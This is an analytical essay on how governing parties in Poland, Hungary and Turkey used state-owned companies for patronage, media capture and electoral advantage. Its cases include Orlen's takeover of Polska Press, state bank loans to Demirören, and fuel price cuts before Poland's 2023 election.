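- Under Civic Platform, local party activists took jobs in the subsidiaries, and two former members of the treasury minister's political office sat on the supervisory board.
- After 2015, Law and Justice councillors and activists returned. For eight months the chief executive was a party politician who had held the same job under its first government.

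Kopińska argues that party nominees now find work in subsidiaries without breaking any law or facing public scrutiny. Jaworowski said in 2024 that the new managers at several companies had found people who held fictitious jobs or were paid under contracts for services they did not provide.

The new boards have audited their predecessors. By May 2025 they had made almost 100 reports to prosecutors, and about 90 former managers had failed to get shareholders' formal approval of their conduct. The Ministry of State Assets (2025) puts the losses from bad investments and unjustified spending at more than 10 billion złoty. The accusers are the people who replaced the accused, and a report to prosecutors is not a conviction. Most of the money Jaworowski cites was also spent on failed projects rather than embezzled. One such project was a power plant at Ostrołęka, which cost 1.5 billion złoty before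 the previous government abandoned it.

Part of a manager's pay could return to the party through membership fees and donations. Totleben and colleagues note that party members with highly paid company posts have to pay much higher fees than ordinary members. Rule of Law's *Investigation in vice-president's case dropped after payment made to PiS* relays a report by the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* that several managers of state companies gave money to Law and Justice at the start of one year. One was a vice-president of Orlen, who allegedly paid 45,000 złoty shortly before prosecutors dropped an investigation into the hiring of a woman. The prosecutors had accepted that there was a business reason for hiring her. Orlen denied any connection and called political donations a private matter.

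The timing does not prove that the payment bought anything, and one donation is little evidence of how much the party received overall. But the source of even a voluntary, legal donation is a concern when the party chose the board of the company that employs the donor. The company could not openly fund the governing party, but it pays a manager well, and the manager supports the party.

The appointments also had motives other than money. In a later article, *Państwo i reguły zarządzania instytucjami publicznymi oraz majątkiem skarbu państwa po 2015* (2018), Kopińska writes that jobs reward people for loyalty and campaign work, and also give a party confidence that its programme will be carried out as it wants. Law and Justice had spent eight years in opposition and had too few experienced people for so many posts, so it promoted outsiders, many of them young. Promoting outsiders gives a party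 managers who owe their careers to it.

### Does a new owner have the right to choose?

The best defence of these replacements is that the state is a shareholder, and shareholders choose managers. Voters elected a government with different plans for coal, banks or nuclear power, and that government cannot be expected to carry out its plans through executives who oppose them. Robert Kropiwnicki, a deputy state assets minister under Tusk, objected to a bill against party appointees because, he said, the state would lose control of its companies.

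In 2017 Law and Justice sent Małgorzata Sadurska to the management board of PZU. She had been a member of parliament for ten years and then head of President Andrzej Duda's office. The sociologist Andrzej Zybertowicz argued at the time that strategic state companies exist to carry out the government's economic policy, so the question is whether the politicians on their boards have enough experience, not whether politicians sit on them.

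Sadurska was a weak candidate by that test. The law required three years in a managerial position. A government minister told parliament that she had headed the supervisory board of ZUS, the social insurance institution, which spends 200 billion złoty a year. ZUS told the Batory Foundation that she had sat on that board for less than two months. Kopińska concedes that Sadurska's three years on a county's executive board and almost two in the president's office probably satisfied the letter of the law. That experience was still little preparation for helping to run Poland's largest insurer.

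Zybertowicz had himself described the danger in a 2013 book. A party appointee without management experience, he wrote, depends on the politician who gave him the job and fills the posts below him with his own dependants. When this happens at several levels, it becomes hard to find one staffed by people who are there only because they know the work.

The comparison with a private owner is also incomplete, because a sole owner bears the full cost of a bad appointment, while many of these companies have other shareholders who bear part of it. Koper reports that Orlen's shares fell 21% after Jasiński's dismissal and KGHM's fell about 16% after its chief executive was fired, as investors complained that they no longer knew what the strategy was. The falls had other causes too, including production problems at KGHM and a weak Polish market.

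Totleben and colleagues' figures do not show whether the state behaves worse than a private owner would. In any given month, most of the private companies in their data had no change of controlling shareholder. A change of government resembles a takeover, after which buyers often bring in their own managers. A fairer test would compare state companies after an election with private companies after a sale. But a change of owner would not excuse the turnover between elections, when the same party was still in control and was dismissing people it had recently chosen. Nor would it justify giving a regional lottery post to a councillor, since a government does not need a loyal lottery director to carry out its economic policy.

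### When spoils become backsliding

Replacing a company's board does not in itself weaken elections, the media or the courts. Civic Platform replaced more than half of the large companies' chief executives after its 2007 victory, and Poland's Freedom House rating improved slightly over the following years. Tusk's coalition replaced about 98% of key managers after 2023, while Poland's V-Dem score rose sharply. Neither period counts as backsliding on the main democracy indices, despite the mass dismissals.

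Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a former president from the Democratic Left Alliance, made the same distinction in a 2018 interview quoted by Totleben and colleagues. He accused Law and Justice over its treatment of public media, the Constitutional Tribunal and the independence of the courts, but expressly not over giving supporters jobs in state companies. He said that practice disgusted him but had become "a tradition" in Poland, which Civic Platform and his own party had also followed.

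Kwiatkowski (2017), in *Pułapki rewolucji kadrowej* ("Traps of a personnel revolution"), agrees that it is not unusual for a new government to replace staff. But he finds the pace after 2015 unusual, and above all the hasty rewriting of formal rules during a bitter political conflict.

How a government replaces people is a better guide to the seriousness of what it is doing than how many it dismisses. If it uses appointment powers that the next election winner will also have, it is taking spoils. Changing the law to take such powers away from its opponents, or to remove people whose independence the law had protected, is more serious.

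The regional environmental funds, which hand out about 8 billion złoty a year, mostly from the EU, are one example. Kopińska explains that regional assemblies appointed five of the seven members of each fund's supervisory board, and Law and Justice's opponents dominated 15 of the 16 assemblies. In 2017 Law and Justice passed a law that ended all the supervisory board members' terms and let the environment minister appoint their successors. The assemblies had prepared by changing the funds' statutes so that supervisory boards could choose managers only unanimously. Law and Justice then passed a second law that allowed the government's regional governors to appoint the managers if the regions did not. Neither law changed the funds' tasks or powers, but within months 11 of the 16 funds had entirely new management boards.

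Voters had given the opposition some say over public money by electing those assemblies, and the governing party passed legislation to take it away. The replacements at Orlen and Tauron were different because Law and Justice mostly used votes and appointment rights that its predecessors had used against it.

Kopińska argues that the change after 2015 was different in kind, even in the companies, because the government dropped any pretence of choosing on merit and replaced company boards, senior officials, prosecutors and court presidents almost simultaneously. In one month of 2016, nearly a third of the 1,580 people in the senior civil service left or moved to another post. She cites an estimate by the think tank Civil Development Forum that laws passed in two years vacated at least 11,368 public jobs. The government also seems to have broken existing rules at times. The articles of the state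 arms group PGZ required at least five years of relevant professional experience, but in December 2015 its supervisory board appointed a manager whose known background was in a local club of newspaper readers and a family pharmacy. He lost the post after ten months.

Her argument is strongest for prosecutors, judges and civil servants, because their work includes applying the law to the government, a duty the head of a copper mine does not have. But company managers become relevant to backsliding if they use the firm's money to help the governing party win, for example by advertising in newspapers that support it. A party that has just replaced nearly all of the managers can more easily ask them to do this.

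Expecting to lose power does not reliably restrain parties either. Kopińska reports that observers think Danish politicians are reluctant to fill posts with unqualified supporters because parliament is fragmented and governments change often, so any advantage would be temporary. Polish parties also lost office regularly between 2001 and 2015, but they responded by giving posts to their supporters while they could.

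The same habit made it easy for Tusk's government to regain control of the companies. His ministers needed only enough votes at shareholder meetings, and within nine months they had replaced almost all of the managers they wanted to remove. They did not have to amend the constitution, persuade a hostile president to sign a law or wait for judges to retire.

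## Paying for friendly media and political campaigns

The people a ruling party appoints to run a company also control its money, and in Poland and Turkey some of that money went to media that supported the party. A state-controlled company can buy a publisher, a state bank can lend a friendly businessman the money to buy one, and state firms can advertise in some outlets and avoid others. A government can also own part of the masts, cables and satellites that carry broadcasts, as Hungary's did in partnership with the telecom group 4iG. This is a weaker tool than the other three, because a network's owner can make it harder for a channel to reach its audience but does not choose the channel's editors.

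### An oil company buys the regional press

In December 2020 the oil company Orlen agreed to buy Polska Press, Poland's largest regional publisher, from the German company Verlagsgruppe Passau. The deal gave Orlen 20 of the country's 24 regional dailies, 120 weeklies and 500 news websites, according to the German broadcaster DW. Law and Justice politicians had talked since 2015 of "repolonising" foreign-owned media. *From the regional press to Orlen Press* (Nowicka, Siemaszko and Szuleka, 2023) notes that the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* had named another state-controlled company, PKO Bank Polski, as a possible buyer in 2016.

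Notes from Poland's *Polish state oil giant completes media takeover as editor promises to defend* (2021) gave the reported price of Polska Press as 120 million złoty. State Media Monitor's *Polska Press* (2026) puts Orlen's total payment at 210 million, including 131 million for the company itself. The treasury owned 27.5% of Orlen at the time, so other shareholders bore about 152 million of the 210 million złoty. The government did not need a vote in parliament or money from the budget for the purchase.

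Orlen's chief executive, Daniel Obajtek, said that the purchase would help Orlen reach new customers. It did have related businesses, as Klimkiewicz points out in *Orlen's Takeover of Polska Press*: the newspaper distributor Ruch and an advertising agency, Sigma Bis. But Ruch was a poor investment. In a summary of its audits, Orlen (2025) reports that its former managers decided to buy Ruch before they commissioned the analyses meant to justify the decision, and that the group is unlikely to recover nearly 950 million złoty. (These, too, are the new managers' accusations against the old ones.)

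Poland's competition authority approved the Polska Press deal in February 2021. It reasoned that Orlen did not already publish newspapers, so the takeover would not reduce competition among publishers. Adam Bodnar, the human rights ombudsman, appealed. He argued that politicians who control a company can turn its newspapers into propaganda, and that the authority should have considered the constitution's protection of the press.

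In April 2021 a Warsaw court suspended the approval until it could hear the case. Orlen said the suspension had no practical effect because the purchase was already complete, and kept replacing managers and editors. The court dismissed the appeal in June 2022, holding that competition law does not allow a regulator to consider media pluralism, so it never decided whether the takeover harmed press freedom. The ombudsman's office asked for a change in the law instead of appealing further.

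After the suspension, Obajtek had promised that Orlen planned no layoffs at Polska Press, Notes from Poland reported. On 29 April 2021 the publisher removed three editors-in-chief. Nowicka and colleagues count 14 newsrooms where the editor-in-chief changed. MFRR's *Poland*, an alert from a European press-freedom project, reports that many of the new journalists and editors came from the state broadcaster TVP and other pro-government media.

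Nowicka and colleagues interviewed journalists and editors who had worked at Polska Press for 18 years on average. Most said they could choose their topics freely under the German owners, although the company pushed them to write articles that would attract clicks. Some said that after the takeover, certain subjects became off limits and stories favoured the ruling majority or avoided criticising Orlen. One had heard that the party's factions divided up the editors' jobs among themselves.

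Some of these witnesses had lost their jobs, and some admitted they had been prejudiced against the new editors. They also disagreed with each other. One called his new editor extremely right-wing but honest, and others thought the papers were still far from resembling TVP's news channel.

The clearest evidence of political control comes from the 2023 election campaign, when several Polska Press titles refused paid advertisements from two opposition groups, The Left and Third Way. The publisher said the parties' values were irreconcilable with its editorial line, but it was turning away revenue while its print sales were falling. Orlen's own audit later concluded that the publisher's managers had set up a system for blocking advertisements to promote one side, and that the takeover may have had a political motive.

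The influence this bought is hard to measure, and Law and Justice still lost its majority. Polska Press sold about 120,000 newspapers a day in 2022, though its websites reached many more people.

Most of the editors-in-chief left in February 2024, and Orlen's new management replaced the board of Polska Press in March. The publisher then held open competitions covering 20 titles, which drew more than 210 applications. Marek Twaróg, one of the three editors removed in April 2021, returned as editor-in-chief of the whole group. State Media Monitor has found no documented case of sustained editorial direction by the state since these changes. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund put Orlen under observation in 2023 because of the takeover's implications for press freedom, and ended the observation in February 2025.

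Orlen still appoints the publisher's managers. In August 2026 Elżbieta Żuraw, a Łódź city councillor associated with The Left, now a party in the governing coalition, became acting president of Polska Press. Orlen says she does not oversee editorial content.

Orlen has said since 2024 that it will sell the publisher Polska Press, but it had not done so by October 2026. Polska Press lost 81 million złoty in 2024 and 42 million in 2025, and Orlen wants to finish restructuring it before selling. The state assets minister, Wojciech Balczun (2025), told parliament that the matter was for Orlen's management board to decide, because company law forbids a shareholders' meeting or supervisory board from giving managers binding instructions on running the business. This rule gives newspapers little protection, because a government that can choose the managers can usually get what it wants without instructing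 them.

### State banks lend the purchase price

In Turkey, state banks helped businessmen close to the government buy two of the country's main media groups. The first consisted mainly of the newspaper *Sabah* and the television channel ATV. A state agency, the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund, had seized the group over its former owner's debts, and Çalık Holding was the only bidder when the fund sold it. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law was a senior executive at Çalık. Ten years later the Demirören family bought the media companies of Doğan Holding, including the newspaper *Hürriyet* and the channels Kanal D and CNN Türk.

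Hürriyet's *Asset sale collateral inflated, report says* (2009) gives the terms of the first loan, which come from a report by state auditors. The most detailed terms of the second loan appear in a parliamentary question by Burhanettin Bulut, an opposition politician.

| | Sabah–ATV, 2008 | Doğan media, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Çalık | Demirören |
| Price | $1.1 billion | $916 million |
| State lenders | Halkbank and Vakıfbank | Ziraat Bank |
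| Credit for the purchase | $750 million (68% of the price) | $700 million (76%), plus $100 million of working capital |
| Term | 10 years, with no principal due for the first 3 | 10 years, with no principal due for the first 2 |
| Interest | 4.85 points above LIBOR, a benchmark rate between banks | 6.5%, later cut to 4% |

State Media Monitor's *Demiroren Holding* (2025) lists other press estimates of the Ziraat loan, from $675 million to $800 million. Even the lowest estimate is almost three quarters of the price.

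The security for the Sabah–ATV loan was weak, although the interest rate was not obviously favourable. The auditors found that the banks had registered mortgages of 975 million lira on seven of Sabah–ATV's own properties, which an appraiser had valued at 102.7 million lira. They also forecast that the business would be $51.5 million short of cash between 2012 and 2015. The auditors worked for the prime minister's office, so the government could not easily call their findings opposition propaganda, although *Hürriyet* then belonged to Doğan, a competitor of Çalık's.

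Çalık paid the first interest instalment, about $15 million, in October 2008, and from April 2011 had to repay each bank $25 million every six months. It later looked for a buyer. TurkofAmerica's *News Corp Among 3 Bidders for Calik Media* relayed a report that Rupert Murdoch's company had bid $1 billion, less than Çalık wanted. If so, the price the state banks had helped finance was not wildly inflated. The eventual buyer belonged to Kalyon, a group with construction and energy businesses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish media group Sabah-ATV sold to Kalyon group*.

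Media Ownership Monitor's *Kalyon Group* describes leaked recordings which suggest that Erdoğan arranged the second sale himself and that several businessmen supplied the money in return for promises of public contracts. If the recordings are genuine, the government twice moved the same media group to a friendly owner.

The repayment record on the Doğan purchase is worse. Demirören restructured the debt twice. Turkey's state auditor, the Court of Accounts, does not name borrowers, but journalists recognised Demirören by the loan's start date, 5 April 2018, the day before the sale. Duvar English's *Demirören's credit arrears to Ziraat Bank exceed 25 million dollars* calculates from the audit report that the group owed $920 million at the end of 2022, slightly more than the price of the Doğan media companies. The group had paid 586 million lira that year, about $31 million at the year-end exchange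 rate.

Ziraat's general manager told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that the bank was monitoring the loans as live accounts. Demirören said in 2023 that it had paid banks $1.3 billion since 2020, but that figure covers all its lenders. Daily Sabah's *Turkish media owner Demirören's debt revamp talks now cover $2B* (2021) shows that the group had many other debts, including loans for lottery and energy businesses. According to Bulut, the auditors urged Ziraat to take every measure quickly, including legal action. In December 2025 the newspaper *BirGün* reported that the group still owed 33.91 billion lira on the media loan and had not followed its payment plans.

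A borrower in this position needs the bank to be lenient about repayment, and the government controls the bank. The government can therefore influence the newspapers for as long as the debt lasts, even though it owns none of their shares. International observers found that Kanal D covered Erdoğan and his alliance positively in both rounds of the 2023 elections.

But the loan cannot be the only reason for friendly coverage. Demirören already owned another newspaper, *Milliyet*, in 2014, when a leaked recording appeared to show Erdoğan complaining to the head of the family about one of the paper's stories. The government seems to have lent to an owner who was already inclined to cooperate.

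### Advertising by Polish state firms

Tadeusz Kowalski, a media scholar at the University of Warsaw, has tracked where Polish state firms advertise. His figures for 2021 cover 70 ministries and agencies and 122 companies that the state fully or partly owned. Notes from Poland's *Polish state firms direct advertising cash to government-friendly media, data show* (2022) explains that his data came from the research company Kantar, which estimates spending from standard advertising rates and leaves out the internet. Because standard rates don't include discounts, the estimates are better for comparing newspapers or years than for establishing how much anyone actually paid.

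By this method, magazines received 128 million złoty from state advertisers in 2021, and almost half went to opinion weeklies that supported the government. The Reuters Institute at Oxford University cites Kowalski's finding that state-related advertisers provided 45% of advertising revenue at *Gazeta Polska*, 40% at *Sieci* and 23% at *Do Rzeczy*, all pro-government weeklies. Private companies evidently valued *Gazeta Polska*'s readers much less than state companies did, although advertisers do sometimes want conservative readers.

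Critical newspapers lost most of this income after 2015. Koper reported in 2019 that state advertising in *Gazeta Wyborcza*, Poland's main liberal daily, had fallen by 97% under Law and Justice, again by Kantar's estimates. Paweł Lewandowski, a deputy culture minister, told her that state companies had to support media pluralism, and the party said it was correcting an imbalance left by liberal governments. A 97% cut goes far beyond correcting an imbalance, though *Gazeta Wyborcza* may well have received more than its share before 2015.

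The cuts did limited damage to some critical publications. In IPI's *In Poland, critical press hit by loss of state advertising*, the liberal weekly *Polityka* reported no marked effect on its operations. Advertising provided about a quarter of its revenue, and state companies had bought only a small part of that advertising. On this evidence, state advertising helped friendly weeklies survive more than its withdrawal harmed critical ones.

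Owning newspapers also changed where Orlen spent its advertising money. In 2021 it spent 14.5 million złoty on advertising in Polska Press titles, 34% more than the year before, according to Klimkiewicz. On one day in January 2022, dozens of its regional papers and most of Poland's largest dailies carried a paid interview with Obajtek on their front pages. A later audit by Orlen found a "blacklist" of media outlets.

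Opponents of Donald Tusk's coalition accuse it of moving state companies' advertising to commercial media that favour the new government. Kowalski's 2021 figures are too old to test this claim. The coalition controls the same advertising budgets as the previous government did, and company managers can redirect the money without any change in the law.

### Campaigns on company money

State companies also paid for political messages more directly. A group of them set up the Polish National Foundation in 2016 to promote Poland's image. In September 2017, while Law and Justice was trying to change the courts, the foundation ran billboards and television spots inside Poland that portrayed judges as dishonest and unaccountable.

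In a later case, prosecutors have charged the former head of Orlen's charitable foundation with approving almost 4.7 million złoty for advertisements about a referendum that the Law and Justice government called in 2023, according to Notes from Poland's *Ex-head of state energy giant Orlen's charitable foundation charged over political use* (2026). The government held the referendum on the same day as the parliamentary election, so promoting it could also help the party's campaign. No court has yet decided whether the payment was a crime.

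State auditors found other spending that benefited the party. Central European Times reports that state companies sponsored pro-government media galas, including one where *Gazeta Polska* gave awards to party officials, and that the copper company KGHM ignored rules against sponsoring political activity.

### Hungary's private owners

Fidesz built a larger pro-government media system than Law and Justice did, with much less help from state shareholdings. ARTICLE 19's *Poland*, a statement about the Polska Press takeover, describes how businesspeople close to the Hungarian government bought regional newspapers in Hungary and turned them into pro-Fidesz outlets. In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 outlets gave them to a single foundation, KESMA. Viktor Orbán's government then exempted the merger from competition review by declaring it of national strategic importance.

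Much of these outlets' income came from public money. VSquare, an investigative journalism site, calculates that Orbán's governments spent €235.3 million on "information campaigns" between 2010 and 2018, most of it in loyal media. It also cites a Kantar figure of €225 million in state advertising for pro-government private media in 2018 alone. If Kantar based that figure on standard advertising rates, as it did in Poland, the actual payments were probably lower.

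From 2018, much of the state's campaign work went to companies owned by Gyula Balásy. On 4 May 2026, about three weeks after Fidesz lost the election, he offered the companies to the state in an interview, bringing a notarised document with him. XpatLoop's *Media Mogul in Hungary Known as Fidesz 'Poster Boy' Resigns Shares* (2026) reports the interviewer's figure of more than 350 billion forints (€962 million) in contracts in recent years, mostly from the cabinet office and the state communications office. Balásy valued the businesses at 80 billion forints or more, denied overcharging and said the public sector was best suited to the work.

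Márk Radnai, Tisza's deputy leader, dismissed the offer as an attempt to escape blame. He said Balásy's companies had made 25 billion forints a year in profit while subcontractors did much of the work. Over eight years that would be 200 billion forints, or 57% of the contract total, so either the profit figure is too high or the two figures cover different periods.

The state was these companies' main customer, which gave them every reason to please it, so it could direct them without owning shares. Balásy's offer would give the state ownership only after the party that had hired him lost power.

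### What the 2026 media law changed

Tisza's parliamentary majority passed a media law in the summer of 2026, by 145 votes to 39. Insight Hungary's *Hungary passes law dismantling Orban's public media system* (2026) reports that the law ended the terms of the heads of public media and of the members of the Media Council, which regulates broadcasting. It also replaced the public media organisations with two new companies, one for radio and television and one for the national news agency.

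Law and Justice had also used a law to end officials' terms, at the regional environmental funds. Fidesz and a media association objected that the government had not consulted the public. But Tisza gave its opponents a share of control. A new nine-member body will choose the heads of both companies and oversee their finances. The government side, the opposition and professional media organisations each choose three members, so a government that wants to install a supporter will need votes from outside its own camp. According to Daily News Hungary, anyone who has been a minister, member of parliament, mayor or party official in the past five years cannot head either company.

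The law also creates a Press Fund to support independent outlets that follow "the norms of ethical journalism" with public money. This could help newspapers that lost state advertising under Fidesz, but a later government could interpret those norms to favour outlets that support it.

### How much of this needed a shareholding?

Media capture in Poland depended more on state-controlled companies than it did in Hungary. Orlen, a cash-rich oil company, bought Polska Press and supplied the managers who replaced its editors, and state firms bought much of the advertising that supported friendly weeklies. Without Orlen, Law and Justice might still have found private buyers, as Fidesz did.

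The party strengthened its hold on public television through legislation, so selling every state-owned share in Orlen would not have changed how TVP, the public broadcaster, covered the 2023 campaign. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, cites international observers who found that TVP's coverage of the government in that campaign was overwhelmingly positive, while most of its coverage of Civic Platform was sharply negative.

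In Turkey, state ownership of banks was important to both large purchases, because a private bank might have refused such loans or enforced repayment sooner. But the alleged financing of the Kalyon purchase suggests that public contracts could replace state credit. Official advertising was small by comparison. The Demirören group received 33.2 million lira of it in 2020, or about $5 million, while its debt to Ziraat was in the hundreds of millions.

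Hungary is the strongest evidence that a government can capture much of the media without owning shares. The government paid for the campaigns from the budget and exempted the merger of privately owned outlets from review. State shares mattered less, though MCC, a college close to Fidesz, received shares in MOL and also acquired media holdings. Banning the state from owning companies would not have prevented most of this.

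Governments can also gain power over media companies without buying shares in them or lending them money. Before Poland's 2025 presidential election, Tusk's government put the two largest private broadcasters, TVN and Polsat, on a list of protected companies. According to the Reuters Institute, this was widely seen as an effort to keep the media independent at a time when foreign and domestic bidders were showing interest. The listing allows the government to block a buyer, and a later government could use that power to keep out an owner who would be too critical.

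Shareholdings mattered more when power changed hands. Tusk's government could replace the management of Polska Press through Orlen within months. Magyar's government cannot appoint editors at a privately owned newspaper, though it can stop giving the owner advertising contracts. But a state shareholding also makes it easy for the next government to recapture a publisher. If Orlen has not sold Polska Press by the parliamentary election due in 2027, the winner will inherit influence over 20 regional dailies.

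## Gathering energy, banking and telecom firms under political control

Fidesz and Law and Justice both assembled large companies while in office. In Poland, one state-controlled company usually bought another, so control stayed with whoever cast the treasury's votes. In Hungary, the government put public money and state assets into companies that ended up mainly under the control of businessmen close to Viktor Orbán. As a result, Donald Tusk's government inherited a much bigger Orlen in 2023 than Law and Justice had in 2015, while Péter Magyar's government inherited only a small stake in a bank that public money had helped to create.

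### A state insurer buys a bank

In December 2016 the Italian bank UniCredit agreed to sell 32.8% of Bank Pekao, Poland's second-largest bank, for 10.6 billion złoty. The state-controlled insurer PZU took 20% and the state's Polish Development Fund took 12.8%. Law and Justice presented the deal as bringing a bank back into Polish hands. UniCredit sold willingly because it was short of capital.

The government gained influence over a larger share of Pekao's votes than it owned. The treasury owns only about 34% of PZU, so its economic interest in Pekao was the fund's 12.8% plus roughly a third of PZU's 20%, or just under 20%. But it could influence how PZU and the fund voted their combined 32.8%. The government already controlled PKO Bank Polski, so it could now choose the managers of Poland's two largest banks.

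### Orlen and Lotos

Orlen bought the power company Energa in 2020 and merged with the refiner Lotos and the gas company PGNiG in 2022. The Lotos merger is the most controversial of the three because Orlen had to sell much of what made Lotos valuable.

The treasury, which owned 53% of Lotos, signed a letter of intent with Orlen in February 2018. Orlen expected the merged company to compete better abroad, withstand market swings and make energy security easier to coordinate. *Połączenie Orlen SA z Grupą Lotos SA*, a 2025 report by the state audit office (NIK), found that Orlen had not estimated any of these benefits when it signed and never set a measure for judging whether the merger had succeeded. An Orlen director told the auditors that the company could not model the results until it knew what the European Commission would demand.

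The Commission reviews large mergers in the EU, and it objected that the two companies would together have more than half of Poland's wholesale fuel market. In July 2020 it approved the merger on condition that they sold these assets:

| Assets | Buyer |
|---|---|
| 30% of the Gdańsk refinery, with the right to use half its capacity, and a wholesale fuel business | Saudi Aramco |
| Lotos's half of an aviation fuel venture | Saudi Aramco |
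| 417 petrol stations | MOL |
| Nine fuel terminals and two bitumen plants | Unimot, a private Polish company |
| A biofuel producer | Rossi Biofuel, part of the Envien group |

NIK valued the assets at 9.9 billion złoty after debt, and Orlen valued them at 8.2 billion. The final contracts came to 5 billion less than NIK's valuation and 3.4 billion less than Orlen's. NIK called this mismanagement. The biggest gap was in the refinery stake. NIK had valued that stake at 4.6 billion złoty in an earlier audit, *Poland's fuel safety in the shadow of the merger of oil giants* (2024), but Aramco paid 1.1 billion.

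Charlish, Florkiewicz and Wlodarczak-Semczuk report in *Polish prosecutors to investigate Orlen takeover of Lotos, MP says* that Orlen, after the change of government, said the merger was transparent and lawful and that Polish and European authorities had supervised it. Notes from Poland reported that Daniel Obajtek, who ran Orlen from 2018 to February 2024, insisted that the company sold the refinery stake at the market price and that the merger produced 20 billion złoty in savings and other gains. In its February 2023 strategy, Orlen expected about half that amount from all its recent takeovers.

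The better defence of the low price is that Orlen had to sell to complete the merger, but this does not justify the merger itself, which Orlen could have abandoned. Orlen had 18 months, including an extension, to find buyers, and the buyers knew the merger depended on them. Only Aramco and MOL made binding offers for the refinery package. A consultant had warned the state assets minister that Orlen might not get a market price under these conditions. The gap between the price and Orlen's own valuation is also harder to dismiss than NIK's higher estimate.

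NIK was not a natural ally of Tusk, since its president at the time, Marian Banaś, had been a finance minister under Law and Justice before he fell out with the party. Still, not all of its criticism holds up, and Obajtek was right about the retail network. NIK lists the network among the benefits Orlen failed to achieve, saying the merged company had fewer petrol stations than the two companies had before. But a footnote in the same report gives 3,404 stations before the merger and 3,511 after it, partly because Orlen acquired stations from MOL in Hungary and Slovakia.

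The evidence on energy security is mixed. Orlen says that Aramco's contract can cover up to 45% of the group's crude oil needs and helped it stop buying Russian oil. The companies signed the preliminary sale agreements in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But the state lost influence over about 20% of the market for refined fuels made in Poland, and Aramco may export its share, though it had not done so by the time of NIK's 2025 report. Even the industry minister in Tusk's government, who had no reason to defend Law and Justice, told NIK that the asset sales had not harmed fuel security, apart from a temporary shortage of storage space. The minister did acknowledge the longer-term risks that NIK had identified.

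Aramco also gained a veto over 18 kinds of decision at the Gdańsk refinery, including mergers and dividend policy. The refinery's supervisory board cannot approve new investments above 500 million złoty without the vote of at least one Aramco appointee. A former Orlen board member told NIK that Aramco had asked for the veto in negotiations, while an Orlen director attributed it to the Commission's conditions. Orlen and Aramco voted unanimously at every shareholder meeting up to September 2024. But a government that had promised more national control over fuel had let a foreign company block major decisions at one of Poland's two main refineries. Tusk's government cannot remove that right by replacing Orlen's board.

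NIK's 2024 audit also found that the state assets minister barely supervised the merger. He copied Orlen's estimates of the benefits into his analyses without access to the underlying data, and he asked the cabinet to approve the deal by a written procedure that left no room for discussion. Orlen kept NIK's auditors out until after the change of government. Although the state controlled appointments at Orlen, it evidently did not control what the managers did with public assets.

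### Cheap petrol before an election

By 2023, Orlen had about 60% of Poland's fuel market, so its prices affected almost every driver. At the end of August, about six weeks before the parliamentary election, it began cutting its wholesale petrol price from 5,403 złoty per cubic metre. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that the price had fallen by nearly 12.7%, or about 0.69 złoty a litre, by 3 October. Average prices at petrol stations fell by around 10%.

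World oil prices were rising at the time and the złoty was weakening, which should have pushed Polish fuel prices up. Czech drivers crossed the border to fill their tanks, and Orlen appealed to Poles not to hoard. Several analysts concluded that the company was holding prices down to help Law and Justice.

The wholesale price rose by 24 złoty on 18 October, three days after the vote, and by another 21 złoty the next day. The złoty had strengthened after the election, making crude oil cheaper for Polish refineries, so the exchange rate could not explain the increase. Robert Tomaszewski, an energy analyst at the think tank Polityka Insight, said the price was still well below what market conditions implied, but Orlen had started to make it more realistic.

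Orlen strongly denied manipulating prices. It said the post-election rise was about 0.02 złoty a litre and would not affect customers. Daniel Kostecki, a market analyst, publicly asked where Orlen was getting so much cheap fuel, but the company did not answer. The timing is strong circumstantial evidence, but it cannot show who ordered the cuts or why.

According to Puls Biznesu's *Prokuratura chce uchylenia immunitetu i zatrzymanie Daniela Obajtka* (2026), prosecutors now say they have evidence that Obajtek ordered staff to keep petrol at no more than 5.99 złoty a litre from 1 October 2023 to election day, 15 October. They also allege that he personally monitored the operation as losses grew, that more than 600 stations ran out of fuel and that Orlen lost over 4.1 billion złoty. If they can prove that the price limit was due to end on election day, it will be hard to explain on commercial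 grounds.

The estimate of the loss needs more scrutiny. In 2024, prosecutors were using an estimate of 1 billion złoty, based on information from an Orlen shareholder (Notes from Poland, 2024). If the new figure is right, private shareholders bore about half the loss.

Law and Justice lost its majority despite the cuts. They may still have won it some votes, although some drivers recognised them as an election tactic. One told The Irish Times (2023) the day before the election that the price cut was "obviously political".

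### The cases against Daniel Obajtek

Obajtek now represents Law and Justice in the European Parliament, whose consent prosecutors need before they can charge or detain him. They indicted him in December 2025 for abuse of powers, according to Notes from Poland (2026). In July 2026 they presented him with two charges, one over the withdrawal of the weekly *Nie* from Orlen's petrol stations and one for false testimony (naTemat, *Obajtek "dumny z zarzutów" za czasy Orlenu*). He denied guilt, said he was proud of the charges and declined to give prosecutors an explanation until he had seen the evidence.

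The fuel-price investigation is potentially much more serious. On 5 October 2026 the Internal Security Agency detained five current and former Orlen managers, including a former management board member, according to Prokuratura Krajowa's *Zarzuty za wyrządzenie Orlen S.A. szkody w wysokości ponad 4,1 mld zł*. A court ordered four of them held before trial, with the possibility of bail. Ten days later Waldemar Żurek, who is both prosecutor general and justice minister in Tusk's government, asked the European Parliament to let prosecutors charge Obajtek, arrest him and hold him before trial. This was the fourth request to lift his immunity, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Żurek wystąpił do Parlamentu Europejskiego o uchylenie immunitetu Daniela Obajtka* (2026). The alleged crime, large-scale mismanagement, carries a sentence of up to 25 years.

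Obajtek replied that if prosecutors wanted to arrest him because Poles had paid less than 6 złoty for petrol, they could, as long as Tusk shared his cell. He reasoned that Tusk had promised petrol at 5.19 złoty and had said as prime minister that state companies should look after Poles' welfare, not make profits (Nieścierowicz 2026, *Obajtek zakpił z ruchu Żurka*).

This argument has some merit, since a government can legitimately decide that cheap fuel is worth a smaller profit. But it can announce the policy, ask parliament to fund it and keep filling stations supplied. The alleged scheme was secret, cost private shareholders money and lasted only until the vote.

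Orlen's account of the episode changed with its management. In October 2026 the company's press office answered Obajtek with a chart of its 2023 wholesale prices and remarked that the election was easy to spot on it. It blamed him for broken pumps and a halt in fuel imports, then boasted that Poland now had the lowest fuel prices in the EU. So a state-controlled company is still taking the government's side against an opposition politician, even if it is right about the prices.

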